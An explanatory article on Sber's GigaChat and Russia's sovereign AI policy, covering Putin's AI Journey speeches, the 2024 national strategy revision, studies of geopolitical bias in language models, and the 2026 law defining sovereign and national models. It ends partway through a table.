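# GigaChat and Russia's sovereign AI policy since Putin's 2023 AI Journey speech

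## Putin's November 2023 speech and the Russian models it named

GigaChat is a family of large language models, and a chatbot built on them, from Sber, Russia's largest bank, which is state-controlled. It is central to a policy now known as sovereign AI, which aims for Russia to have its own language models, under Russian control, instead of depending on foreign ones. Vladimir Putin publicly argued for this aim on 24 November 2023, in a speech to an AI conference in Moscow. A revised national AI strategy followed in February 2024, and a federal law defining "sovereign" and "national" models followed in July 2026.

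A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting it. Developers feed it an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's internal numbers until it becomes good at predicting the next token. The finished model writes its answers the same way, one likely token after another. Developers usually then train the model further on sample answers and human ratings, which sets its tone and determines what it will refuse. A model trained on few texts about a subject will handle that subject badly, and where most of the texts take one side, the likeliest answer tends to take that side too. English is the most common language on the web, so there is good reason to ask what these models learn about people who speak other languages.

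Interest in such models surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Sber was already spending heavily on AI. Aaj TV's *Putin says West cannot have AI monopoly* (2023), a Reuters report, describes how German Gref, the bank's head, moved the once staid Soviet savings institution into AI, cloud services and smart devices. Sber announced GigaChat in April 2023, though only in test mode, according to The Moscow Times (2023). Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine, followed in May with YandexGPT, which it built into its voice assistant Alice. Sber also had an image generator called Kandinsky, and Yandex had one called Shedevrum.

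Putin praised GigaChat in 2023 at AI Journey, an annual conference run by Sber, the company that makes GigaChat. According to Business Report's *AI Journey International conference Moscow* (2023), a sponsored item, the 2023 meeting was the eighth and ran from 22 to 24 November, with more than 200 speakers from Russia, India, China, Brazil and elsewhere. Putin was a regular guest. In 2019 he told the conference that Russia could become one of the world's leaders in AI, as TASS, the state news agency, reported. In 2022 he called there for mass adoption of AI within the decade, according to TASS's *Russia needs to mass implement AI in all areas this decade — Putin*.

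### The speech of 24 November 2023

Putin spoke for more than half an hour. TASS reported him saying that language models and image generators had been little more than a research direction a few years before and had become ubiquitous in the year since his last visit. He then spoke mostly about who makes these systems and from what material.

Daily Sabah's *Putin aims to step up AI to fight 'dangerous' Western monopoly* (2023) quotes the speech most fully. Putin argued that many current systems are trained on Western data for a Western market and therefore reflect Western ethics and norms of behaviour, including those Russia objects to. He said such systems use only English-language data for creative tasks, because this is convenient and profitable for their developers, and that an algorithm can then indicate to the machine that Russian science, music and literature do not exist. He complained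 that both search engines and generative models sometimes "ignore and cancel" Russian culture. Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), a paraphrase of the speech by an independent Russian outlet, adds his warning that other cultures could be treated the same way. He also said that AI built to Western patterns could be "xenophobic".

Putin then moved from bias to control, calling the "monopolistic dominance of such foreign technology in Russia" unacceptable and dangerous, according to TASS's *West’s monopoly on AI 'dangerous' — Putin*. He concluded that Russia must use Russian solutions to build AI that is reliable, transparent and safe. He wanted domestic models to reflect the culture and wisdom of all civilisations, but also to rest on the Russian language, the languages of Russia's other peoples and "our traditional values". The last phrase shortens "traditional Russian spiritual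 and moral values", an official formula that recurs in Russian decrees.

Putin asked libraries, archives and public authorities to supply data for machine learning promptly and free of charge, and cited a language collection that Yandex had prepared with institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences as an example. More Russian text would be enough if the only problem were that models are trained on too little of it. But his call for a foundation in traditional values went further, because it was a request for models with a preferred outlook, which no amount of neutral data would supply.

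Little of Putin's argument in November 2023 was new. He combined two earlier complaints, about monopoly in AI and about the West cancelling Russia, and applied them to language models. In 2017 he had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world and, in the same talk, that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, as Fortune (2017) pointed out. He had spoken of cancellation since at least March 2022, a month into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when he said that the West was trying to cancel "an entire 1,000-year-old country", according to Interfax's *West's ruling elites encourage discrimination of all things Russian*.

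Putin said a new edition of the national AI strategy would come shortly, with research on generative AI and large language models as its first priority, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. www1.ru's *Supercomputers, access to technology from the school bench* (2023) lists the practical measures. Russia would increase its supercomputer capacity for generative AI at least tenfold and let scientists use the machines for free. Half a dozen leading universities would concentrate on training AI specialists, and heads of large companies and public bodies would take a course on language models in the first months of 2024. Parliament was to loosen the rules for experimental use of new technology while raising liability for harm. The state would fund applied research on condition that large companies paid part of the cost, tested the results and turned them into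 products that could compete with the world's best. Putin ruled out bans on developing AI, arguing that the work would move elsewhere and Russia would fall behind.

Putin also said that Russia was one of the few countries with its own generative AI, and he named four systems: GigaChat, Kandinsky, YandexGPT and Shedevrum. According to TASS's *Putin highlights need to strengthen Russia’s competitive advantage in AI industry*, he called for whole new markets on this basis. GigaChat was then about seven months old.

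The word "sovereign" seems to have come after the speech. It does not appear in the passages that AFP, TASS and Daily Sabah quoted or in Meduza's retelling, but none of these is a full transcript, so Putin may have used it. By September 2023 he had repeatedly called for "technological sovereignty", a broader slogan that also covered chips and other hardware (The Moscow Times, 2023). The phrase "sovereign AI" appears in an account by Moscow's Higher School of Economics of his appearance at the Valdai Club, a yearly meeting of foreign-policy specialists. *Putin lays out his view of the new world order* (Aris, 2024) dates the 2024 Valdai speech to 7 November, almost a year after AI Journey.

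Some observers doubted that Russia could carry out Putin's plans. AFP, reporting on the speech, noted that thousands of IT workers had left the country to avoid mobilisation and that sanctions had cut off supplies of computer parts. Dubow (2023), in a commentary for The Moscow Times, called the state of Russian AI "grim" and blamed Putin's own policies. He thought the plans might have made Russia a leader if the government had carried them out ten years earlier and kept its soldiers at home.

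### Is the charge of bias true?

Putin claimed that Western models were trained on too little Russian material, that they lean towards Western views, and that someone is deliberately shutting Russia out. The word "cancel" implies intent, but the mechanism he described, a developer using English data because it is convenient, does not require hostility to Russia. The evidence for the three claims differs greatly, so they are best considered separately.

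Thin coverage is plausible, and researchers have measured it in small models. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a multilingual model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It observes that standard international tests rarely reveal gaps in a model's knowledge of local culture; the Russian part of one such test includes excerpts from driving exams and medical protocols. Gamayun's developers therefore wrote their own test, RuBIN, which gives the beginning of a proverb, song, literary quotation, meme or film line and asks how it ends. Native speakers should be able to answer without looking anything up. Several of the models tested did no better than random guessing. Gamayun scored highest, which its developers attribute to a larger share of Russian web text in its training. Because they wrote both the test and the winning model, the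 ranking calls for some caution, but their explanation fits the way these models learn.

In the same test, the cheap fix of adapting an existing model to Russian often brought little benefit, and sometimes the adapted model did worse.

It is less clear how well the large Western chatbots know Russian culture. *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (2025), a study of what models know about food, notes that earlier work on Russian culture in these systems dealt mainly with social and gender bias, and that few researchers had examined cultural knowledge. A small model's failure to finish a proverb does not show that the large chatbots know nothing of Russian literature.

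The charge of a Western slant has attracted more research, of uneven quality. Baysha and Trofimov's *On the Ideological Biases of Generative AI* (2026) comes closest to Putin's argument. Both researchers work at HSE, one of the universities Putin singled out in the speech for training AI specialists. They asked the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to play a political consultant and explain the origins of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. The prompt asked about the roles of Russia and the West in the war in the eastern region of Donbas and in Euromaidan, the Ukrainian protest movement of 2013–2014 that ended in a change of government. They wrote the prompt in English and analyzed the 958-word answer using two methods of discourse analysis, one that looks at which ideas a text links together and another that looks at grammar that hides who did what.

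They concluded that ChatGPT's answer was a black-and-white story despite its promise of neutrality. ChatGPT linked the protests with the rule of law and the fight against corruption, and left out the rival view that tied them to extremism and dependence on the West. It described Russia as trying to keep Ukraine "in its strategic orbit", and the West as having politically "supported" the protesters' demands. The authors also objected that it called the Donbas rebels separatists when their demand was federalisation.

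Baysha and Trofimov's close reading is useful, and the contrast in verbs is real, but they examined only one answer to one prompt. They did not repeat the question, ask it in Russian or put it to another model, so their study cannot show how much of the wording was chance and how much was a consistent pattern. Their standard for judging the answer is also contested, because they treat the change of government as a wholly unconstitutional coup and count ChatGPT's milder phrasing as bias. Yet the answer included points that suit Moscow: that President Yanukovych's removal had not followed every constitutional procedure, that people in Donbas feared nationalist policies, and that Russia saw Ukraine's military ties with NATO as an existential threat.

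A much larger test came in September 2026, in Chupilkin's *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*. He gave twenty statements about the war to three American models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, ten times each in 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 answers. The statements came in opposing pairs. One might say that NATO's expansion bore substantial responsibility for the war, and the other that Russia's expansionist policy did. His score for each language is the average agreement with the ten pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the ten pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100.

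The score was negative in every language, meaning the models' answers favoured Ukraine. Scores ranged from −70 in Ukrainian to −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Russian scored −45 and Mandarin Chinese −43, both slightly less favourable to Ukraine than the average of −48 across countries. The public tended to view Russia more favourably in countries whose languages drew relatively more Russia-leaning answers (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries).

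This is solid evidence of a consistent lean, and it complicates Putin's description of machines that draw on English alone, since changing the language of the question moved the result by tens of points. It does not show that the lean is an error. A score of zero means equal agreement with both sides, not accuracy, and Chupilkin states that his labels record an argument's direction, not its truth. For example, agreeing that Ukraine's recognised borders support its claim to Crimea counts as pro-Ukrainian, and the UN General Assembly has backed that position by resolution. A computer produced and checked the translations, so some of the variation may come from wording. Chupilkin tested no Russian models, so it remains unclear whether the lean is related to where a model was made.

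An earlier study, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025), did include one, and its result fits poorly with the speech. The researchers work mostly at Moscow research institutes and universities, and one of them works at Sber's own AI division. They collected 109 historical events on which two of four powers (the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union) held opposing views. For each event, a model was given a neutral description and a statement of each country's position, then chose one position or answered that both were wrong or both equally right. The table shows the choices made with English prompts on the 25 events where the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed.

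| Model (country of developer) | US view | Soviet view | Both equally right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 76% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 64% | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 52% | 12% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick (US) | 24% | 16% | 52% | 8% |

Sber's model chose the American side more than twice as often as the Soviet side. The gap between it and GPT-4o-mini was three events out of 25. One of the two American models mostly did not choose a side. Some models therefore slant towards American accounts of the Cold War, but the developer's nationality predicts this poorly. Shared training text would explain the slant better, though the experiment did not examine training data.

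The method has weaknesses. Salnikov and colleagues took their events from Wikipedia and used other language models (Grok, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini) to draft some of the national viewpoints before editing them by hand, so the American case may have been better written in places. The events also concern the Soviet Union, so they reveal little about how a model treats Russia today. Translating the prompts into Russian made only a marginal difference. This does not necessarily contradict Chupilkin, whose scores varied in degree between languages but never changed sides. A test that records only which side a model picks would miss most of that variation.

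Instructions affected the answers far more than language did. Asking GigaChat-Max to be unbiased did not change its preference for the American view, but telling it to answer as a Chinese patriot raised its support for China in disputes with the United States from 14% to 100%. A developer can therefore give a model a national outlook with a one-sentence instruction.

None of this research offers evidence that developers deliberately exclude Russian culture. Proof would have to come from elsewhere, such as filters that strip Russian sources out of training data or internal rules on how to treat Russian subjects. Baysha and Trofimov allow that ideological bias can arise either by accident, from unbalanced data, or by design, when a company blocks content it considers harmful. But their example of design is ChatGPT's refusal to draw pictures of American right-wing opinions, which does not concern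 Russia. In *Ontolytic Effects of AI*, a philosophical essay in an HSE journal, Bylieva and Nordmann (2025) criticize Western dominance in technology but reject the idea of intent. They regard cultural distortion in these models as a feature of a technology that rests on English, not as a "willful or even malicious" bias.

Diskin (2024), in *Problem of the “Digital Cancellation” of the Russian Citizens*, uses nearly the same phrase as Putin for another form of deliberate exclusion, the coordinated withdrawal of digital services from people in Russia, which he considers discrimination. His complaint is that companies stopped serving Russian users, and it would apply even if their models covered Russian literature thoroughly.

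## The February 2024 revision of the national AI strategy

Putin signed the promised new edition of the national AI strategy on 15 February 2024, twelve weeks after the speech. Decree 124 amends Decree 490 of October 2019, which created the strategy, and keeps its end date of 2030. The changes run to about 40 pages, according to TASS. They added large generative models, a passage on sanctions and numerical targets.

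### What the 2019 strategy aimed at

The original strategy aimed to improve living standards, protect national security and make the economy competitive, with "leading positions the world over" in AI. Most of its goals had no figures attached, as shown in *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), an English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By 2024 Russia was to have significantly more AI specialists, and microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as any in the world. By 2030 it was to have data centres running on Russian chips and no shortage of specialists. The government was to set target values later, in a separate action plan. In a commentary, CSET (2019) criticised the strategy's lack of concrete deadlines, a budget and means of enforcement.

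The 2019 strategy already included "technological sovereignty" among its binding principles, meaning a necessary level of self-sufficiency, to be reached partly by using mostly Russian AI. Putin's call in 2023 for Russian solutions therefore repeated a four-year-old policy. But the 2019 text does not mention large language models. It lists natural language processing among several technologies, including computer vision and speech recognition.

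The strategy was also supposed to change every three years. The first full revision took more than four.

### New definitions

DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), a short legal summary of Decree 124, lists "dataset", "large generative models", "artificial intelligence model" and "strong artificial intelligence" among the new definitions. The main addition was the vocabulary of generative AI, since the 2019 strategy had already defined a dataset as data processed for developing AI software and described strong AI as a system able to solve varied problems, think and adapt as a person does.

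Osadchuk (2025) explains these terms in *On the Main Trends for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. He works at Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation that connects the government with business and whose AI working group took an active part in the revision during 2023. He describes a large foundation model as one that has at least one billion parameters and serves many different tasks. A large language model interprets and creates text, while a large generative model can also handle images, video and other data.

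One billion parameters is a low threshold that even the small Gamayun model would meet. According to Osadchuk, the strategy supports developing and adapting large foundation models, as well as new architectures and ways of building them. It also calls for conditions in which Russia could create strong AI, which he considers out of reach for now.

### The passage on sanctions

Decree 124 attributes new challenges to the changed economic situation, market changes in 2022 and 2023, and "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" (TASS's translation). Russia officially labels states that have imposed sanctions "unfriendly". The challenges include too little computing capacity, too few domestic AI products and a lack of skilled staff. *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024) also lists dependence on imported hardware, low use of AI in government, legal barriers,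 poor data and cybersecurity threats.

The 2019 strategy blamed "the few leading participants" in the world market for raising barriers against competitors. The revised text blames foreign governments and treats their restrictions on access to AI as unfair competition. Sanctions can explain a shortage of imported hardware, but they explain much less about legal barriers inside Russia or its ministries' slow uptake of AI. The 2019 text already mentioned the shortage of specialists.

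### Targets for 2030

TASS gives three of the new targets with their starting values.

| Measure | 2022 | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|
| AI services sold per year | 12 billion roubles | at least 60 billion roubles |
| University graduates in AI per year | 3,000 | 15,500 |
| Citizens' trust in AI | 55% | at least 80% |

The first two targets require roughly fivefold growth in eight years, or about 22% a year. Sixty billion roubles was worth only about $656 million when Putin signed the decree, and if the target is not adjusted for inflation, rising prices will account for part of the growth. A government can raise trust in AI by making it safer or by advertising it, and the trust target does not distinguish between the two.

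Officials also expect AI to add far more to the economy than AI companies earn. *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024), an account from Russia's Institute of the Information Society (IIS), puts the expected effect at up to 11.2 trillion roubles by 2030, almost 190 times the target for AI services. The larger figure covers gains across all industries, such as lower costs, and depends heavily on which gains economists credit to AI.

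Werner also lists measures for supercomputer power, research publications, workforce skills and adoption by businesses, but does not give their values. Neither he nor TASS mentions a target for generative models themselves, such as one for quality or number of users. Russia could meet all three targets in the table without having a competitive language model.

### Principles and duties

The revised principles include human rights, security, technological sovereignty and support for competition, according to Werner. All four were in the 2019 strategy. The principles for regulating AI include a humanistic approach, respect for human autonomy and free will, non-discrimination, responsibility and attention to risk, according to DataGuidance. Much of that list resembles the principles in Western policy documents.

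Neither summary mentions Russian culture or traditional values. Both could have left out a brief mention in the 40 pages of amendments, but values seem less prominent in the decree than in Putin's speech. He was still raising the subject in November 2025, when he called generative AI a matter of state, technological and "value sovereignty", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The decree gave the government until 1 July 2024 to include the existing federal AI project in a new national project on the data economy, which runs to 2030. National projects are the large programmes through which the federal government funds its priorities. Werner writes that federal agencies must follow the AI strategy in their own plans, while regional and local governments are only advised to do so. State companies should include AI in their strategies.

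### How the strategy can favour Sber and Yandex

The 2019 strategy names no company, and none of the summaries of Decree 124 mentions Sber, Yandex or their models. But Sber had a formal role from the start. It signed an agreement with the government on developing AI in the summer of 2019, shortly before the strategy appeared, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, an HSE report by Gokhberg, Turovets and Vishnevsky (2025).

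A policy of preferring domestic AI can favour particular companies when there are few domestic suppliers. Gokhberg and colleagues name GigaChat, Kandinsky and YaLM, an earlier Yandex language model, as the most popular large Russian models. A ministry or state company that wants a Russian chatbot therefore has few obvious candidates. Other presidential orders increase the number of such customers. Interfax's *Putin orders that measures be drafted to support AI projects* describes an instruction to include AI in the investment programmes of state-run companies. Interfax's *Putin orders faster implementation of AI in state corporations, public entities* describes another, for rules that would require recipients of federal subsidies to use modern technologies, including AI.

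The two companies could also receive grants, since the decree provides for grants to AI developers and promotion of the best organisations. The computing provisions favour them less clearly. Werner says researchers, students and start-ups are to get discounted computing, which would help possible competitors. But the decree also aims to create demand for cloud computing, and Sber sells cloud services.

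The strategy does not guarantee Sber and Yandex this business. Its competition principle bars restrictions on competition between Russian organisations, and publicly supported institutions sometimes choose other models. For example, HSE's research assistant iFORA runs on further-trained open language models, according to Osadchuk. The two companies' advantage comes mainly from their size and early start, and domestic-preference rules reinforce it.

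### The speech and the decree compared

Most of the practical promises Putin made in November 2023 have some counterpart in the decree or in measures that followed within months.

| Promise in the speech | Counterpart in 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Research on generative AI and language models as first priority | Support for large foundation models and new architectures | Osadchuk |
| At least ten times more supercomputer capacity | A measure of supercomputer power, value not stated | Werner |
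| Free supercomputer time for scientists | Discounted computing for researchers, students and start-ups | Werner |
| AI training concentrated in leading universities | 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030 | TASS |
| Free data from libraries, archives and public authorities | Access to various types of data | DataGuidance |
| Looser rules for experiments, with more liability for harm | July 2024 amendments to the law on experimental legal regimes, with provisions on liability | Gokhberg and colleagues |
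| Applied research funded jointly with companies | Plan for six research centres to work on industry commissions | IIS |

Some of Putin's promises became weaker in the strategy. It offers a discount instead of free use, and sets a general aim of widening access to data without requiring archives to hand anything over. The course on language models for senior managers does not appear in the summaries of the decree, though the government could run it without changing the strategy. The largest gap concerns Putin's main complaint, that foreign models misrepresent Russia. The published targets cover money, skills, computing and trust, but include no test of a model's accuracy on Russian culture.

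### Progress since 2024

Officials began collecting data for the strategy's indicators six months after the decree. According to HSE, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko announced a survey of organisations and public authorities starting on 19 August 2024. In the early results, AI use in regional government was most common in the Moscow, Khanty-Mansi and Yamal-Nenets regions, where more than 30% of executive bodies used it. The percentage does not show how much they used it or whether the systems were Russian.

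Dmitry Chernyshenko, then a candidate for deputy prime minister, said in May 2024 that AI had already brought the economy more than 1 trillion roubles and that he expected more than 11 trillion by 2030, according to TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*. Such estimates are hard to check without knowing what they include. In November 2025 Putin repeated the goal of more than 11 trillion roubles and asked the government and regional leaders to work towards it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. These figures don't show whether sales of AI services, graduate numbers or public trust are on course.

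Planned funding for the federal AI project, which the government approved in 2021, was modest. *National strategy*, a page of Russia's national AI portal, lists 24.1 billion roubles from the budget and 5.1 billion from other sources, about $320 million in total at the February 2024 exchange rate. These sums were planned before the revision, so they don't show what the government spent or what Decree 124 added.

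Osadchuk put the number of research centres at 12, and the Russian economy ministry's 2026 slides, *Coordination of the AI Research Agenda in Russia*, show 13 leading centres. Officials had planned in May 2024 to select six centres for applied research, but it is unclear from the IIS account whether these would be new, so the small increase does not prove that the plan failed.

Russia seems to have missed the 2019 goal of matching the world's best microprocessors by 2024. The revised strategy, issued that year, listed dependence on imported hardware as a problem. Adoption was also uneven. Gokhberg and colleagues found that demand for AI came mainly from large businesses, and pointed to high costs, a lack of staff and poor basic digitalisation in some industries. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* (2024) warned that shortages of investment, equipment and personnel could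 stop the updated strategy.

In its slides, the economy ministry names the United States and China as the leading countries and puts Russia in a group trying to catch up, with India, South Korea, Japan and the European Union countries. The 2019 strategy had aimed for world leadership.

### The proposed strategy to 2036

In April 2026 the government was instructed to write a national plan for introducing AI in every sector, with a strict schedule to 2030 (www1.ru, 2026). The plan was ready by 24 November, according to a headline on the website of the state broadcaster Vesti.

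Two days later, at AI Journey, Putin proposed updating the strategy itself to 2036 and approving a national action plan. According to Balakirev's Vesti report, *Putin Proposed Updating Russia's AI Strategy to 2036* (2026), Putin said that leadership in AI requires people and autonomous systems to work well together, as well as advanced products, and that Russia should reorganise management, production, the economy and social services around that aim. He named a shortage of electricity as one of the barriers. On the same day he proposed a public-private partnership system for building data centres quickly, according to Vedomosti's *Putin Proposed Updating the National AI Development Strategy to 2036* (2026).

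A renewal in early 2027 would fit the three-year cycle set in 2019. It would also come three years before the 2030 targets are due, so the government could replace them before anyone has to report whether Russia met them.

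## How GigaChat and YandexGPT came to be treated as national assets

GigaChat and YandexGPT gained their special standing through Putin's speeches and then the 2026 AI law, not through the national AI strategy, which set goals for Russian AI as a whole. The law offers privileges to large models under Russian control and excludes any model whose developer is foreign-controlled.

### Who owns Sber and Yandex

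The Russian government holds 50% of Sber plus one share. The finance ministry bought the stake from the central bank in 2020 with money from the National Wealth Fund, the state's oil savings. GigaChat has therefore belonged to a majority state-owned company since its launch.

When Putin named YandexGPT among Russia's own systems in November 2023, Yandex's Russian business still belonged to Yandex N.V., a Dutch holding company listed on Nasdaq. In February 2024, Yandex N.V. agreed to sell the business for 475 billion roubles (about $5.2 billion) to a group of Russian investors that included Yandex managers. The sale closed in July. The former parent kept some projects abroad and renamed itself Nebius Group. Yandex's language models now had Russian owners, but the buyers were private, so Yandex did not become a state company like Sber.

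### From Valdai to the presidential commission

At the Valdai Club on 7 November 2024, Ruslan Yunusov, a co-founder of the Russian Quantum Center, warned Putin that chatbots were planting foreign ideologies in young people's minds. He argued for developing Russian AI instead of banning foreign systems. Putin agreed that a ban was impossible and that foreign platforms shape people's worldviews. He said that Russia should use everything available but also develop its "own sovereign artificial intelligence", and that Sber and Yandex were doing this quite successfully. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* quotes the exchange at length.

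Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, was already urging governments to build "sovereign AI" in February 2024, although T-invariant credits Putin with coining the term. The outlet also argues that Russia's version is mainly military, because drones need far less computing power than leading chatbots. That may be true of spending priorities, but Putin was answering a question about chatbots and what they teach young people.

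A month later, at AI Journey, Putin spoke of "worldview sovereignty". He said that the people who design algorithms have their own values, language and national interests. He wanted Russian AI to draw on the country's philosophers, religious thinkers and historians as well as its mathematicians, according to the Kremlin transcript, *AI Journey international conference* (President of Russia, 2024). He praised new releases from Sber and Yandex, and mentioned the work of T-Bank, the telecoms company MTS and the internet company VK.

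For the first time, the president's office was using Sber's model to sort the appeals that citizens send to Direct Line, Putin's annual televised question-and-answer session. Specialists at the exhibition told Putin that the model helped editors process the appeals ten times faster. He said the government would use the results to set tasks for ministries and governors, and he wanted authorities at every level to use the tool.

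His demands became firmer at the next AI Journey, on 19 November 2025. Bryanski (2025), in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, reports that he said language models can influence the views of entire nations and that Russia could not accept dependence on foreign ones. He invoked "value-based sovereignty" and asked for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian generative models, with a focus on data centres and nearby power supplies. At Valdai he had been content to use foreign systems alongside Russian ones, but he now said that Russia should use only Russian models for national security and intelligence work, so that data would not leave the country.

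Putin created a presidential commission on AI by decree on 26 February 2026. Its tasks, listed in TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*, cover much of what he had wanted from the task force. The commission coordinates federal and regional authorities and the central bank, and develops measures on foundation models, computing capacity, electronic components and electricity.

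### How business criticism changed the law

The digital development ministry published the first draft of an AI law on 18 March 2026, as BGP Litigation's *The AI Law in Russia* (2026) notes. The draft covered the development and use of AI systems in general. Large companies objected, including the oil producer Rosneft, the grid operator Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon and the online retailer Wildberries. *Sber Fits the Sovereign Model, Yandex the National One* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the dispute using reporting by the business daily RBC.

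The critics objected mainly to requirements that sovereign and national models be trained only on data of Russian origin and created only by Russian citizens. The companies warned that these rules would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20–40% and double the time needed to bring products to market. They argued that every Russian system uses foreign components and open datasets, and that too little Russian text is openly available. The cost estimates may be high, since they came from businesses that wanted looser rules. The point about components is harder to dismiss, because the draft might have excluded every model it was supposed to promote.

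A presidential council on civil legislation also objected, finding that parts of the draft AI law contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In June the government presented a much narrower bill, cut from 21 articles to 13. Its title now promised to support AI development, where the old one had promised to regulate the use of AI. The government removed:

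- the requirements for exclusively Russian data and exclusively Russian staff;
- a ban on cross-border AI solutions;
- rules on liability for harm and on copyright in works made by AI;
- compulsory labelling of AI-generated content;
- support measures for data centres.

It also dropped a third category, the "trusted" model. Antipov says the sovereign and national categories replaced it, but Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI, requiring ‘respect for traditional Russian values’* (2026) describes it as a stricter category that appeared alongside them in the first draft. Meduza's account fits better with the companies' complaints, which were already about sovereign and national models.

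The reference to traditional values stayed in the bill, although it had also drawn questions. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill in all three readings on 7 and 8 July. Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ.

### The tests for a sovereign and a national model

The law applies to large foundation models. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), such a model must meet four conditions: it has at least one billion parameters, performs intellectual tasks at or above a human level, suits many different tasks, and can serve as a basis for other software. The law therefore does not cover a narrow system such as a shop's recommendation engine. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists GigaChat and YandexGPT as examples of large foundation models, alongside ChatGPT,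 Gemini and DeepSeek. Being covered by the law therefore gives a model no special status, and it must pass further tests to get one.

| Test | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A legal entity under Russian control | Same |
| Control of the model | The developer creates the model and sets and changes its characteristics at every stage | The developer sets and changes the essential characteristics, which the government will list |
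| Reproducibility | The developer can repeat the whole development process, including training | Not required |
| Foreign components | No express permission | Permitted under an open-source licence |
| Data centres | In Russia, with a Russian owner | Same |
| Content | Confirmed compliance with Russian law and traditional values | Same |

Reproducibility is the most demanding of these tests. According to Denuo, it extends to the initial coefficients, the values from which training starts. Denuo gives the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of open systems that Russian businesses build on. A company that builds on someone else's open model will usually fail the test, because developers who publish a model's weights rarely publish all the data and steps needed to retrain it. The national category suits such companies.

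Meduza writes that a sovereign model must use "exclusively Russian components", but Pepeliaev Group and Denuo describe a test of control and reproducibility, with no separate rule that every component be Russian. Their wording is more detailed and so the safer guide, though it leaves room for argument about foreign software tools. Both firms mention tests of where the data centre is and who owns it, but neither mentions a test of where the chips were made.

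The sources also differ on the ownership threshold. Thotahewage and Tarasenko give it as 50% or more of the capital, but the law firm Firm.One, in *Law on Supporting the Development of AI Technologies* (2026), gives it as more than 50% of the votes, as do Pepeliaev Group and Denuo. Those votes must belong, directly or indirectly, to the Russian state, a region, a municipality or Russian citizens with no other nationality. Sber meets this requirement through the government's stake. Yandex would probably have failed it under its Dutch parent. A foreign partner may hold a minority share in a qualifying developer.

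### The check against traditional values

The law left the procedure for checking a model's values to the government. Sostav's *Ministry Develops Rules for Regulating and Developing AI in Russia* (2026) describes the draft rules that the digital development ministry published for public comment on 27 November 2026. A testing laboratory would first examine whether the model complies with the law and fits the "cultural context". The ministry proposes the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences as the laboratory. The developer would then apply to the ministry, which would check the documents and send them to the security agencies for approval. A government commission on digital development would make the final decision, and approved models would enter a public register.

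Sostav calls the laboratory independent. The institute may well be independent of Sber and Yandex, but it belongs to a state academy, and the security agencies and the government commission could still reject a model it had approved. It is also unclear how a laboratory would measure cultural fit. Examiners can check a model's legality against written prohibitions, but they would have to rely much more on their own judgment to assess "traditional values".

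That uncertainty could affect a model's answers well before any examination. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) notes that the law neither lists banned questions nor dictates answers. But it argues that developers who want the status must still satisfy the state, so they may refuse more questions than the rules require or fall back on official wording. This prediction is based on developers' incentives and cannot yet be tested because the register does not exist. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

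Prime's *Digital Ministry Develops Documents on Regulating AI Models in Russia* (2026) reports that the draft rules would also require developers of national models to be free to train them further, even where this changes what the models do. A foreign model that a company has renamed but cannot alter would not qualify.

### What the status is worth

The law entitles developers of sovereign and national models to state support, which may include money, property, guarantees and information. In August, *Prompt for Change* (Bely, 2026) reported plans for simpler paperwork and favourable terms for renting data-centre capacity. The ministry's draft rules would add access to government data for training, except personal data and legally protected secrets. Developers could also request data not yet in any government catalogue, which would bring Putin's 2023 appeal to archives and public authorities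 closer to a formal procedure.

The law also lets them train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or if the work is publicly available without technical barriers. Denuo expects this use to be free, since the law does not mention payment. The exemption does not cover personal data in the same material. In return, developers must secure their models, set operating rules and keep technical documentation. The law provides for liability but sets no specific penalties, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

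The government may name cases in which only sovereign or national models are permitted, a power that could matter more than any grant. The law does not otherwise ban foreign models. Interfax gives government information systems as the example, while Grigorenko's office cited important critical infrastructure in June, according to Kapranov's *Government Proposed Criteria for National and Sovereign AI* (2026). In November the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, said such models should also have priority in education and health care, as Tserkovny reported in *At Least Two Sovereign AI Models to Be Registered in Spring 2027* (2026). Each use the government reserves would enlarge the market closed to ChatGPT and other foreign services.

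Its provisions take effect in stages.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
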